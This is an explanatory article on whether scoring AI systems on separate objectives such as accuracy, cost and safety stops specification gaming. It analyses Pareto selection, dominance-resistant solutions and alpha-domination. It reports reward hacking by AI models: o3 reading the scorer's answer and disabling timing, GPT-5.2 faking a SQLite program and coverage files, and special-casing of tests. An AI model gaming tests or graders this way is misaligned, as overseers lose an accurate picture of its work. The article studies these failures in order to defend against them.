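# Does scoring AI systems on several separate objectives prevent specification gaming?

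## Specification gaming and the case for separate scores

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated measure while defeating the measure's purpose. When the measure is a reward used in training, researchers usually call it reward hacking. It appears wherever people give an optimizer a numerical goal, and it has a long record in game-playing agents, evolved circuits and, more recently, language models that write code. One popular defence is to score every candidate system separately on several measures, such as accuracy, cost and safety. A candidate that cheats on one measure should then score badly on another, and whoever is choosing will notice. How well this works depends on the rule for comparing the scores and on the kind of cheating.

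A well-known case, one of 26 collected in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) and used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would track progress in the race. But the game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and in one lagoon the targets kept reappearing. The agent circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

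The boat agent had no concept of a race, but a language model may game a specification even when it can tell that the user wants something else. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. The scoring program timed the routine and compared its output with a precomputed correct answer. o3's code searched the running scoring program for that answer, returned it, and disabled the synchronization that the timing relied on. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set, RE-Bench. METR suggests that the difference may be partly because the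 model could read the entire scoring function on the RE-Bench tasks.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as an action that the developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on the evaluation function. This definition covers both the boat and o3, and it applies whether or not the system meant to cheat. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only when the agent's own commands show its purpose, and records ambiguous specification gaming separately. That stricter standard is sensible when auditors accuse particular models of particular acts, but the broader definition fits a question about selection better because a selection rule uses scores and does not consider intent.

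### Goodhart's law

Designers care about a system's true quality, but they rarely have a number for it, so they use a measure that approximates it. The trouble begins when they select on that measure. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with noticing it first and distinguishes several ways it happens, two of which matter most here.

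A score can stop tracking true quality even when nobody cheats. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but among the very tallest people, the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest. A measured score is true quality plus some error, so choosing the top score from a large pool selects for both. The harder the search, the more of the top score can be error. A score can also fail because people or programs respond to being measured. In Manheim's example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so starts to grade students on the number of questions they ask. The students then ask more questions without learning more.

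Designers cannot always measure the right thing. Sometimes it is too rare to learn from. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a dungeon game in which wins are easy to detect but so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing. Developers therefore commonly train agents on the game's running score, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. In other cases the data record something related to the goal rather than the goal itself. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, discusses a study of medical records in which a colonoscopy and an accidental injury were among the best predictors of a future stroke. The records showed who had seen a doctor and received a billing code for stroke, so the model had mostly learned to find people who use a lot of health care. People also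 care about more features of the world than anyone can list for a machine. The formal model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) is based on this premise.

Researchers can at least estimate the gap between a model's reward and the true quality of its answers. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model judges each answer against a list of criteria, and its scores serve as the training reward. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from a different model family scores the same answers against a separate set of questions. If the training judge's scores are much higher than the stronger judge's, the model in training has learned to produce answers that its judge overrates. The stronger judge's scores are still only an estimate of true quality, but they can help detect gaming of the training judge, which is the hope behind separate scoring.

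### Comparing candidates without adding up their scores

An objective, or axis, is a measured quantity scaled so that higher is always better (cost becomes economy). A candidate $x$, which might be a model, a prompt or a program, has a list of scores $s_1(x), \dots, s_m(x)$ instead of a single number. Pareto dominance is the standard way to compare two such lists without deciding how much one objective is worth in terms of another. Candidate $x$ dominates candidate $y$ if $s_i(x) \geq s_i(y)$ on every objective $i$, and $s_j(x) > s_j(y)$ on at least one objective $j$.

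Three translation programs might score (70, 50), (70, 40) and (60, 65) for accuracy and economy. The program at (70, 50) dominates the one at (70, 40) because it is equally accurate and cheaper to run. Neither (70, 50) nor (60, 65) dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates, so here it contains (70, 50) and (60, 65). The definition doesn't rank those two, so somebody has to choose between them or add another rule. The front also depends on which other programs are in the pool. If the program at (70, 50) were withdrawn, the one at (70, 40) would join the front without having improved.

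Selection rules differ in selection pressure, meaning how strongly they favour better candidates over worse ones. Pressure ranges from none, when candidates are drawn by lot, to very strong, when only the top scorer out of a thousand is kept. A search needs pressure to improve anything, but the pressure acts on the scores, so it favours exploits as readily as quality. A Pareto comparison can also lose its pressure as the number of objectives grows, until nearly every candidate is on the Pareto front.

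The effect of selection depends heavily on where it takes place. In a search or a training loop, a program repeatedly generates candidates, scores them, keeps some, and builds the next batch from those. An exploit that survives one round is carried into later rounds and refined. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues give some idea of the size of the effect. They compared four pairs of openly available models, one from before and one from after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later model gamed its specifications more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The final choice of one system for release can't create new exploits, because the candidates are finished, but it can pick a candidate that already has one. Similarly, METR notes that o3 received no reward from the scores on METR's tests, so its cheating there is evidence of what it had learned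 in training.

Designers can keep the scores separate in either training or selection and merge them in the other. A developer might train on a weighted sum and then choose which version to release from a table of separate results. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, propose something closer to the reverse, in which the learning phase produces a set of policies (ways of behaving), each the best for some way of valuing the objectives, and a later selection phase picks one. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, put the Pareto comparison inside the training loop.

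### The case for keeping the scores apart

Ba and colleagues also state the case most directly. They train image generators with reward models, which are programs that predict how much people will like an image or how well it fits the prompt. When training hacks one reward, they write, "other reward models can detect the abnormality and assign degraded scores." In a similar case, they trained a generator on one reward alone, CLIP, and tracked three others. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.27% and another reward, ICT, by 6.16%, while two measures of human preference, HPS and HP, had fallen by 2.78% and 4.38%. The average of those four changes is a gain of about 1.6%, so anybody who looked only at the average would have concluded that the generator had improved.

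The ICT score rose while two of the three other measures fell, even though ICT predicts human preferences far better than CLIP does (about 88% accuracy against 60%). If the designers had chosen a different second measure, they would have seen nothing wrong.

Ba and colleagues measure the share of images that beat the original model's on every reward, so an image that gains on one reward but drops on another doesn't count. Human evaluators preferred the images from their Pareto-based method nearly 80% of the time. That is a good result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the Pareto comparison, because the method also sets a separate target for each prompt and uses another AI model to detect and remove reward models that have started to fail. The removal step suggests that the other rewards were not enough of a safeguard on their own.

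A further argument for separate scores is that a weighted sum can reward trade-offs nobody chose. If accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, a system that gains 10 points of accuracy by losing 30 points of safety comes out 2 points ahead. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models, reports a real case. The developers rewarded an agent with a weighted sum of five parts: correctness, grounding in sources, cost, avoiding redundant steps, and taking valid actions. Around training step 1302, accuracy began to fall while the behavioural scores and the total kept rising. Because each part was rewarded independently, the agent could gain the easy points while letting correctness fall. The problem was visible in the separate scores but not in the sum used for training.

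Vamplew and colleagues want AI systems to keep their objectives separate throughout. They were responding to a paper by David Silver and co-authors, which held that maximizing a single reward is enough to produce general intelligence. Vamplew's group objects that building generally intelligent systems on a single reward carries "unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour". People who specify rewards won't get them right the first time, and their priorities will change. If the objectives are separate, an overseer can see after a failure which trade-off the system made and what the alternatives were, then pick a different policy without retraining everything. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the general position to a 2018 paper by Vamplew and co-authors, which framed alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, as a multi-objective problem.

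Anyone who chooses one system from a table of scores applies some weighting, whether or not they write it down, so the separate scores still get combined into a single judgment. But keeping the table lets other people inspect the scores and change the weighting after the results are in, which they can't do if only the total is recorded.

One argument for separate scores is that a set of measures is harder to game than one. Thomas recommends "a slate of many metrics for a fuller picture" and advises against combining them into a single score, a position Thomas later developed in a paper with David Uminsky. Thomas's example is diversity at technology companies, where the hiring rate means little without promotion rates, retention and several other figures, and where even the full set needs to be read alongside first-person accounts. Manheim explains that different measures usually call for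 different behaviour and partly conflict, so a trick that serves one tends to hinder another. Measuring more also protects things that would otherwise count for nothing, such as science, art and physical education in a school scored half on reading and half on arithmetic.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, suggest more cautiously that several equally weighted objectives "may also help to mitigate against Goodhart's law" if the measures are somewhat uncorrelated and the rule for combining them lets no objective dominate. They add that they did not test this. The first condition matters most. Manheim has the same reservation, and warns that adding measures may be unwise when a single trick works on all of them. If pupils can cheat on every exam by the same method, a school gains no protection by adding subjects.

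### Three kinds of exploit

The case for separate scores rests on an assumption about how an exploit affects the other scores. Compared with the same candidate without the exploit, those scores can fall, stay the same, or rise.

A trade-off exploit raises one score and lowers at least one other. In *What Broke & Why*, for example, the agent's behavioural scores rose while its accuracy fell. Advocates of separate scores have this kind of cheating in mind. But the scores alone don't prove cheating, because an honest design that gives up some accuracy to save money produces the same pattern.

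Some exploits raise one score and leave the other measured scores unchanged. The typical example is special-casing, in which a program checks for the particular inputs used in a test and returns the answers that pass, without solving the general problem. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues set out to provoke this by giving models programming problems in which one test had a wrong answer marked as correct, so a program could pass every test only by departing from the task as described. A few extra lines to handle that one input need not make a program noticeably slower or less safe.

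A common exploit raises several or all scores at once, usually through something the scores share. In *Rubric Dropout*, a single call to one judge marks every criterion, so a style of answer that judge rates highly can raise many marks together. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI agents, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, after failing to compile the database program SQLite, read the test file and wrote a fake program that gave the right replies to the test's queries. It also created dummy files to satisfy a separate check on code coverage. More checks of that sort would have helped very little while the model could read them all. Thomas's post has an older example, though Thomas uses it to make a different point. Essay-grading software checks sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar, and computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words does well on it.

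Five invented coding agents will serve to compare selection rules. Each has a score from 0 to 100 on accuracy, economy and safety.

| Candidate | What it is | Accuracy | Economy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Honest and balanced | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| B | Honest and cheap | 70 | 85 | 88 |
| C | Tampers with the tests; the safety score registers it | 99 | 55 | 20 |
| D | A, plus special-casing of the visible tests | 85 | 60 | 90 |
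| E | Honest and weak | 65 | 55 | 80 |

C uses a trade-off exploit. Like o3 in METR's tests, it interferes with the scoring, so its 99 for accuracy is almost no evidence of how well it codes. Its safety score is low only because the safety tests include a check for tampering. Without that check, the tampering would lower none of C's scores and would be a costless exploit. The kind of exploit therefore depends as much on what the tests measure as on how the system cheats.

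D's exploit raises its measured accuracy by five points without changing its real performance, which matches A's on tasks outside the visible tests. E uses no exploit but performs worse than A, and a rule that guards against cheating must still distinguish the two. None of the five agents has a common exploit, which would raise every score. An agent that did could score 99 in every column, and its row would look just like that of an excellent system that uses no exploit.

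## Which exploits a Pareto comparison removes and which it keeps

In a Pareto comparison of the five coding agents in the table, D dominates A because they tie on economy (60) and safety (90) and D scores higher on accuracy, 85 to 80. D gained that lead entirely by special-casing the visible tests. A, B and D each dominate E, which scores lower than all three on every objective. No agent dominates B, which has the highest economy, or C, which has the highest accuracy (99).

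The Pareto front is therefore B, C and D, two of which use exploits. The comparison removes A, an honest agent, because D dominates it. It also correctly removes E, which really is worse than A.

The case for separate scores was that C's safety score would expose it. Anyone who reads the table will notice the safety score of 20, but the dominance test doesn't use it. C would stay on the front even if its safety score fell to 0, because a rival would still need an accuracy score of at least 99 to dominate it.

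### Why this happens with any set of scores

A Pareto comparison keeps any exploit that scores strictly higher than every other candidate on at least one objective. Suppose candidate $x$ does so on objective $i$. A candidate $y$ that dominated $x$ would need $s_i(y) \geq s_i(x)$, and no other candidate scores that high. So nothing dominates $x$, however bad its other scores are and however many other objectives there are.

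Ties weaken this protection, because one candidate with the top score on objective $i$ can dominate another that shares it. On an easy test, where honest agents also score 100, one of them will probably dominate an agent that got its 100 by tampering and did badly on safety. The protection is strongest on hard tests, where only a cheating agent gets the top score.

Let $x'$ be candidate $x$ with an exploit that raises its score on objective $k$ and changes nothing else. Then $s_k(x') > s_k(x)$ and $s_j(x') = s_j(x)$ for every other $j$, so $x'$ dominates $x$ by definition. A candidate with a common exploit that lowers no score dominates its honest original for the same reason. Dominance is transitive and D dominates A, so any candidate that dominates D also dominates A. A Pareto comparison therefore never removes D while keeping A. Adding more objectives doesn't help A unless the special-casing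 lowers D's score on one of them.

In practice, measurements are noisy, so exact ties are uncommon. If the economy and safety scores each carry a small independent random error, D beats A on both about one time in four and dominates it. The rest of the time, both agents stay on the front. A can't dominate D as long as D keeps its lead in accuracy, so noise may keep the honest agent on the front but won't remove the exploit.

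The comparison does remove an exploit when another candidate dominates the one using it. For example, A, which scores 80, 60 and 90, would dominate C if C's tampering had raised its accuracy only to 79. A would also dominate the weak agent E if somebody added D's special-casing to E and raised its accuracy from 65 to 70. So Pareto selection filters out cheating that raises scores only a little, and it filters more when the pool contains strong honest candidates. To survive, a cheating candidate must beat each honest rival on at least one score, which can be different for each rival.

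An agent that does nothing can be on the Pareto front when cost is one of the objectives. The benchmark τ-bench tests customer-service agents and grades them largely on whether a database ends up in the right state. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the database should not change, so an agent that does nothing passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent which returns immediately scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. If evaluators added cost as a second objective, this agent would be on the Pareto front for both sets of tasks because no agent that attempts them could cost less, and it would stay there even if it passed no tasks.

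Something similar happens in real searches. In *Evolvability Degeneration in Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2022), Liu, Virgolin and colleagues evolved mathematical formulas to fit data, with accuracy and small size as the two objectives. No formula is smaller than one with a single component, so only another one-component formula can dominate it. Copies also survive, because formulas with identical scores don't dominate each other. In 30 runs on one data set, with a population of 500, one-component formulas always made up more than 30% of the population, and formulas with more than 20 components hardly ever appeared.

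The small formulas in that experiment were legitimate solutions under the stated objectives, not exploits. But Liu and colleagues measured how often formulas of different sizes produced accurate offspring, and found that small ones rarely did. A search can therefore waste much of its effort on candidates that are excellent on one objective and useless as a starting point for anything else. To address this, the researchers limited how many formulas of each size could survive, based on how often formulas of that size had produced accurate offspring.

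### Dominance-resistant solutions

C is on the front because it is the best at something, but a bad candidate can also last a long time without being the best at anything. Ikeda, Kita and Kobayashi (2001) named such candidates dominance-resistant solutions in *Failure of Pareto-based MOEAs*. (MOEAs are multi-objective evolutionary algorithms, which breed new candidates from each round's survivors.) Such a solution is extremely poor on at least one objective, yet the search almost never finds anything that dominates it. Ikeda, Kita and Kobayashi were challenging the assumption that a solution which has gone undominated for a long time must be close to optimal.

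Their example has two variables, $x$ and $y$, each between −50 and 50, and three objectives to minimize:

$$f_1 = x^2, \qquad f_2 = (x-20)^2, \qquad f_3 = y^2.$$

Lower scores are better. The first objective pulls $x$ towards 0 and the second pulls it towards 20, so every $x$ between 0 and 20 is a reasonable compromise. Neither objective pulls $y$ away from 0, so the truly optimal solutions are the points with $y = 0$ and $x$ between 0 and 20.

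The point (8, 40) has values 64, 144 and 1600, and the last of these is terrible. Almost anybody would prefer the point (12, 6), which has values 144, 64 and 36. But (12, 6) doesn't dominate (8, 40), because it is worse on the first objective. To dominate (8, 40), a point needs $x^2 \leq 64$, so $x$ must be between −8 and 8. It also needs $(x-20)^2 \leq 144$, so $x$ must be between 8 and 32. Only $x = 8$ satisfies both, so the dominating points all lie on one line segment, with $y$ between −40 and 40. A search that changes both variables by random real amounts has no chance of landing on that segment.

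The point (−3, 10) is easier to dominate because $x$ is outside the range of sensible compromises. Any point with $x$ between −3 and 3 and $y$ between −10 and 10 is at least as good on all three objectives. These points fill a rectangle, so a random search will soon hit one. Dominating points are hard to find when $x$ is already a good compromise, which is true for 20 of the 100 units of its range. So almost nothing dominates the points in about 20% of the search space, including those where $y$ is as bad as it can be.

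Ikeda and colleagues ran two algorithms on this problem: a simple Pareto-based algorithm with a population of 100, and a predator-prey model. In the predator-prey model, each "predator" compares solutions on a single objective and kills the worst one it can reach, so a predator that uses $y^2$ will kill (8, 40) however good its $x$ is. The Pareto-based algorithm had done better on an ordinary test problem, but on this one its population spread over the entire band with $x$ between 0 and 20, at every value of $y$, while the predator-prey population gathered close to the true optimum.

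They then proved that the difficulty affects a whole class of problems. Suppose the choices split into two independent blocks, where $x$ affects only the objectives $f_1, \dots, f_K$ and $y$ affects only the objectives $g_1, \dots, g_L$. Let $x^*$ be Pareto-optimal in its own block and let $y^*$ be a poor choice in the other. Then $(x, y)$ dominates $(x^*, y^*)$ exactly when $x$ matches $x^*$ on every $f$ objective and $y$ dominates $y^*$ on the $g$ objectives.

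A pair $(x, y)$ that dominates $(x^*, y^*)$ must be at least as good on every $f$. Since nothing dominates $x^*$ in its own block, the pair can't be strictly better on any $f$, so all the $f$ values must be equal. The strict improvement must therefore come from the $g$ objectives, so $y$ dominates $y^*$. The converse follows from the definition of dominance. Usually the values of $x$ that give equal results on every $f$ form a set of zero size, so random changes won't find them.

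A coding agent might have this structure if the choice of model and prompt determined its accuracy and economy, while a separate filter determined its safety. An agent with an unbeatable combination of accuracy and economy could then have a useless filter, and only an agent with exactly the same accuracy and economy but a better filter would dominate it. A search could still find such an agent, because pass rates on 100 tasks take only 101 values, so exact ties do occur, and because the search can change the filter and leave the rest alone. Ikeda and colleagues note that an algorithm that alters one variable at a time can find the dominating points in their example. But that method also fails if the problem is rotated so that each variable affects all the objectives.

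In *Weak Pareto Boundary*, Zheng, Deng and Wang (2025) measure the resistance as 1 divided by the probability that an outcome drawn uniformly at random dominates the candidate. For (8, 40) that probability is zero, so the resistance is infinite. For a candidate a small distance $\Delta$ from a boundary of such points, the probability is proportional to $\Delta^\nu$, where $\nu$ is the number of objectives on the boundary that can't improve without making others worse. Halving the distance therefore divides the probability by 4 if $\nu$ is 2, and by 16 if $\nu$ is 4. Ikeda's group had left open whether real problems behave this way, and Zheng and colleagues list several that do, including the automatic design of game maps and a version of the travelling-salesman problem with several objectives.

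The way many algorithms choose among candidates on the same front makes this worse. *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced NSGA-II, the algorithm in which the one-component formulas multiplied. NSGA-II ranks candidates by dominance first. When a front has more members than there are places left, it keeps those farthest from their neighbours in score space, so that the survivors cover a wide range of trade-offs. It treats candidates with the highest or lowest value on any objective as infinitely far from their neighbours, which puts them ahead of the rest of their front.

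Agent C would qualify on three counts, since it has the highest accuracy, lowest economy and lowest safety on the front. Being the least safe agent on the front is enough to give C priority. Li et al. make the general point in *Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Algorithm Based on Dominance and Decomposition* that most rules for maintaining diversity prefer dominance-resistant solutions. This preference matters more when the front is large, because the tie-breaking rule then determines most selections.

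### Alpha-domination

Ordinary Pareto dominance has no exchange rate between objectives, so a tiny advantage on one can keep a solution from being dominated despite an enormous disadvantage on another. Ikeda and colleagues proposed adding minimum exchange rates. They write that the exact rate between dollars and euros may be hard to state, but it is safe to assume that a dollar is worth at least 0.1 euro and a euro at least 0.1 dollar. Designers could set similar minimums between objectives.

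Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the least that one point on objective $j$ is worth in points on objective $i$. With scores where higher is better, define

$$g_i(x, y) = s_i(x) - s_i(y) + \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}\,\bigl(s_j(x) - s_j(y)\bigr).$$

Candidate $x$ alpha-dominates candidate $y$ if $g_i(x,y) \geq 0$ on every objective $i$ and $g_i(x,y) > 0$ on at least one. If every $\alpha_{ij}$ is 0, this is ordinary dominance. If every $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1, each $g_i$ is the difference between the two candidates' totals, so the rule compares unweighted sums. Values in between allow a candidate to dominate even if it is slightly worse on one objective, as long as it is much better on others.

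In the three-objective example, (12, 6) is 80 worse than (8, 40) on the first objective, 80 better on the second and 1564 better on the third. If all the exchange rates equal $\alpha$, (12, 6) alpha-dominates (8, 40) once $1644\alpha \geq 80$, or $\alpha$ is about 0.05. Even a weak exchange rate therefore lets an ordinary good solution remove a point that was almost unbeatable without one.

Ikeda and colleagues tested three values of $\alpha$ with their Pareto-based algorithm. The true front runs from $x = 0$ to $x = 20$, but the rule also removes its ends, where a small loss on one objective brings a large gain on another. The remaining part runs from $20\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ to $20/(1+\alpha)$.

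| $\alpha$ | Part of the true front that remains | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | $x$ from 5 to 15 (half) | Solutions close to the front, with the ends missing |
| 1/9 | $x$ from 2 to 18 (80%) | An intermediate result |
| 1/100 | $x$ from about 0.2 to 19.8 (98%) | A wide front, with more poor solutions left over |

For the coding agents, compare D with C. D is 14 points behind on accuracy, 5 ahead on economy and 70 ahead on safety. With one value of $\alpha$ throughout, the accuracy condition is

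$$-14 + \alpha(5 + 70) \geq 0,$$

which holds once $\alpha$ reaches 14/75, or about 0.19. The other two conditions hold for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. So at about 0.19, D removes C, and the tampering agent leaves the front. An exchange rate of less than a fifth of a point is a modest thing to ask of designers who care about safety.

But if the safety tests had missed the tampering and given C a 90, C would be well ahead on accuracy, level with A and D on safety and only 5 points behind them on economy. It would alpha-dominate A once $\alpha$ reached about 0.26 and D once $\alpha$ reached about 0.36, so the remedy would remove C's competitors.

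No value of $\alpha$ lets A beat D either. A is 5 points behind D on accuracy and level with it on everything else, so A has no advantage for $\alpha$ to multiply, and $g$ for accuracy stays at −5. Ikeda and colleagues prove, as a corollary, that ordinary dominance implies alpha-domination, so D removes A at every value of $\alpha$.

A third agent also can't remove D without removing A. The formula adds up differences in scores, so $g_i(x, z) = g_i(x, y) + g_i(y, z)$, and any agent that alpha-dominates D must also alpha-dominate A. B, for example, would remove A once $\alpha$ reached 0.43, but it wouldn't remove D until 0.65. Between those values, D stays on the front only because of the five points it gained by special-casing, and an agent with the same real abilities that didn't special-case would already have been removed.

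### Removing bad extremes without losing good ones

Ikeda and colleagues lost part of the true front in their experiments, but thought this was mostly harmless because people might never choose such extreme solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) disagree in *The dilemma between eliminating dominance-resistant solutions and preserving boundary solutions*. They point to satellite mission planning and software engineering, where someone who cares mainly about one objective may want those solutions.

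A legitimate extreme solution can look just like a dominance-resistant one. In one test problem with two objectives to minimize, the true Pareto front includes the points (0, 1) and about (0.0001, 0.66). Moving from the first point to the second worsens the first objective by only about 0.0001 and improves the second by about 0.34. Any rule that lets a large gain offset a tiny loss will therefore delete (0, 1), even though it is the only solution that reaches 0 on the first objective.

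Wang and colleagues tried six algorithms on this problem, five of which can remove dominance-resistant solutions. Four of those five found only solutions near the centre of the front. One of the four was a modified NSGA-II that mixes a share of the average score into each objective, a method closely related to alpha-domination. The fifth did find the extremes. It selects by hypervolume, the volume of score space that a set of candidates dominates.

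On a harder problem with three objectives, ordinary NSGA-II failed almost completely. Its final solutions covered a hypervolume of about 0.006, compared with 1.05 to 1.12 for the other five algorithms. In the modified NSGA-II, a very small correction left many bad solutions in place, and a large one moved all the solutions to the centre of the front. The researchers judged the hypervolume method the most promising remedy, though it needed careful tuning and took too long to run with five or more objectives.

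Zheng and colleagues tested three more recent algorithms: one with a relaxed, alpha-type dominance rule, one that breaks the problem into many weighted subproblems, and one based on hypervolume. All three still kept dominance-resistant solutions, and none of the wider set of algorithms they examined did well on every kind of problem.

The same dilemma arises with the coding agents. Suppose an honest agent F scores 99 for accuracy by using a lot of computing time, and scores 5 for economy and 70 for safety. D is 14 points behind F on accuracy and 75 points ahead on the other two scores combined, as it is with C. So D removes F at the same value of $\alpha$, about 0.19. A team with a hard problem and a large budget might well have wanted F.

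Separate exchange rates can distinguish these two agents. If one point of safety is worth at least 0.2 points of accuracy and all the other rates are 0, D still removes C but not F. However, the designers have to know in advance that a low safety score is a warning sign, while a low economy score only means higher costs.

They also have to put the scores on comparable scales. *Effects of Dominance Modification on Hypervolume-based and IGD-based Performance Evaluation Results* (2023) shows that widening the dominance rule and mixing the objectives together are the same approach, and that both require normalizing the scores first. Ordinary dominance doesn't need this, because it depends only on which of two numbers is larger. If safety were scored from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, D's safety lead over C would shrink from 70 to 0.7, and no single value of $\alpha$ would let D remove C.

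## How Pareto selection weakens as objectives are added

Each of the five coding agents has only three scores, but real evaluations often have many more. Every added objective gives a candidate another chance to beat a rival at something, and a single advantage is enough to stop that rival from dominating it. As objectives are added, a Pareto comparison can therefore remove fewer candidates, and the outcome depends more on the rule used to choose among the rest.

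### The chance that one candidate dominates another

Suppose two candidates, $x$ and $y$, have random scores on $m$ independent objectives, with no exact ties. On each objective, $x$ has the higher score with probability 1/2. To dominate $y$ it must have the higher score on all $m$, which has probability $(1/2)^m$. The probability that $y$ dominates $x$ is the same, and both can't happen at once, so the probability that one of them dominates the other is

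$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m = \frac{1}{2^{m-1}}.$$

The probability that one of two random candidates dominates the other is $1/2^{m-1}$ with $m$ objectives, which is 1/2 with two objectives, 1/4 with three and 1/512 with ten. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) derives the same figure and extends it to many comparisons. Among $\mu$ random pairs, the probability that no pair contains a dominating candidate is $(1 - 1/2^{m-1})^\mu$. For 100 pairs, this is practically zero with three objectives and about 82% with ten.

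The same arithmetic gives the one-in-four chance that D dominates A when economy and safety are noisy ties. With nine noisy ties instead of two, the chance falls to about one in 512, so a long list of scores protects A, the honest agent, from being dominated. But A still can't dominate D, so the comparison almost always fails to rank either agent above the other.

### How many candidates reach the front

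In a pool of 100, a candidate has 99 rivals, and any of them might dominate it. The front is therefore smaller than the figures for a single pair suggest. Bentley and colleagues (1978), in *On the Average Number of Maxima in a Set of Vectors and Applications*, found a recurrence for its expected size. Let $A(n,d)$ be the expected number of candidates on the front when $n$ candidates have random, independent scores on $d$ objectives. Then

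$$A(n,d) = A(n-1,d) + \frac{A(n,d-1)}{n},$$

with $A(n,1) = 1$ and $A(1,d) = 1$.

This follows from considering the candidate with the lowest score on the last objective. It can't dominate any other candidate, so it doesn't affect which of the other $n-1$ are on the front. On average, $A(n-1,d)$ of them are. The lowest scorer joins them only if no other candidate dominates it on the remaining $d-1$ objectives, because every other candidate beats it on the last one. Its scores on those $d-1$ objectives are as random as any other candidate's, so its chance of being on the front for those objectives is the average share of candidates on that front, $A(n,d-1)/n$.

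With two candidates and two objectives, the formula gives $1 + 1/2 = 1.5$, which is right because half the time one candidate dominates the other and half the time both are on the front. With 100 candidates and two objectives, it gives $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/100$, or about 5.2. The calculation for each further objective uses the results from the previous one.

| Objectives | Chance that one of two candidates dominates the other | Expected number on the front, out of 100 |
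|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 25% | 14.3 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 27.9 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 43.9 |
| 6 | 3.1% | 59.4 |
| 7 | 1.6% | 72.5 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 82.5 |
| 9 | 0.4% | 89.4 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 93.8 |

The Pareto comparison removes about 95 of the 100 candidates with two objectives, but only about six with ten. A larger pool helps only a little. With 1,000 candidates and ten objectives, the recurrence still gives a front of about 765 candidates.

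Allmendinger and colleagues counted the Pareto-optimal solutions directly in 30 small artificial problems. Each problem had 1,024 possible solutions, one for each combination of ten yes-or-no choices, and each choice made a random contribution to every objective. Pareto-optimal solutions made up less than 5% of the total with two objectives, about 50% with seven, and more than 99% with 20. These problems have more structure than a pool of random scores, but the Pareto front grows in much the same way.

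When nearly every candidate is on the Pareto front, an algorithm that selects by dominance has little basis for choosing between them. Corne and Knowles (2007) write in *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* that such algorithms become, in the limit, equivalent to picking at random from the current front. In *Quantifying the effects of objective space dimension in evolutionary multiobjective optimization* (2007), they tested this effect on a problem whose objectives were each fairly easy to optimize alone, and measured how much of the true front a search had found. With ten objectives, random search compared favourably with a well-known evolutionary algorithm.

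Random selection at least doesn't favour exploits that game the specification. But it doesn't favour good work either, so designers who add objectives to catch cheating may lose the selection pressure they were relying on to find better systems.

### What a fourth score does to the five agents

A, B and D all dominate E, the honest but weak agent. Suppose the designers add a fourth objective, brevity, which rewards short programs. E writes very short programs and scores 90. D scores slightly less than A on brevity because its special-casing takes a few extra lines.

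| Agent | Accuracy | Economy | Safety | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 90 | 72 |
| B | 70 | 85 | 88 | 60 |
| C | 99 | 55 | 20 | 65 |
| D | 85 | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| E | 65 | 55 | 80 | 90 |

Now all five agents are on the front. E is there because no other agent is as brief, although it is no better at coding than before. A has returned because it beats D by two points on brevity. The extra score helps here because D's special-casing, which previously lowered none of its scores, now lowers its brevity score and so becomes a trade-off exploit. But D is still on the front, and so is C, which tampers with the tests.

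Adding an objective can remove a candidate from the Pareto front only if a rival had exactly the same scores on the earlier objectives. If $y$ dominates $x$ on the longer list, $y$ is at least as good as $x$ on everything in the shorter list, so either $y$ already dominated $x$ or their scores on that list were identical. An extra objective can bring an honest candidate back to the front alongside one that games the scores, but someone still has to choose between them.

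E would not even need to be good at anything in particular. If the fourth score were pure noise, E would beat A, B and D on it one time in four. With $k$ noise scores, E stays off the front only if at least one of the three beats it on all of them. The probability of this is

$$\frac{3}{2^k} - \frac{3}{3^k} + \frac{1}{4^k}.$$

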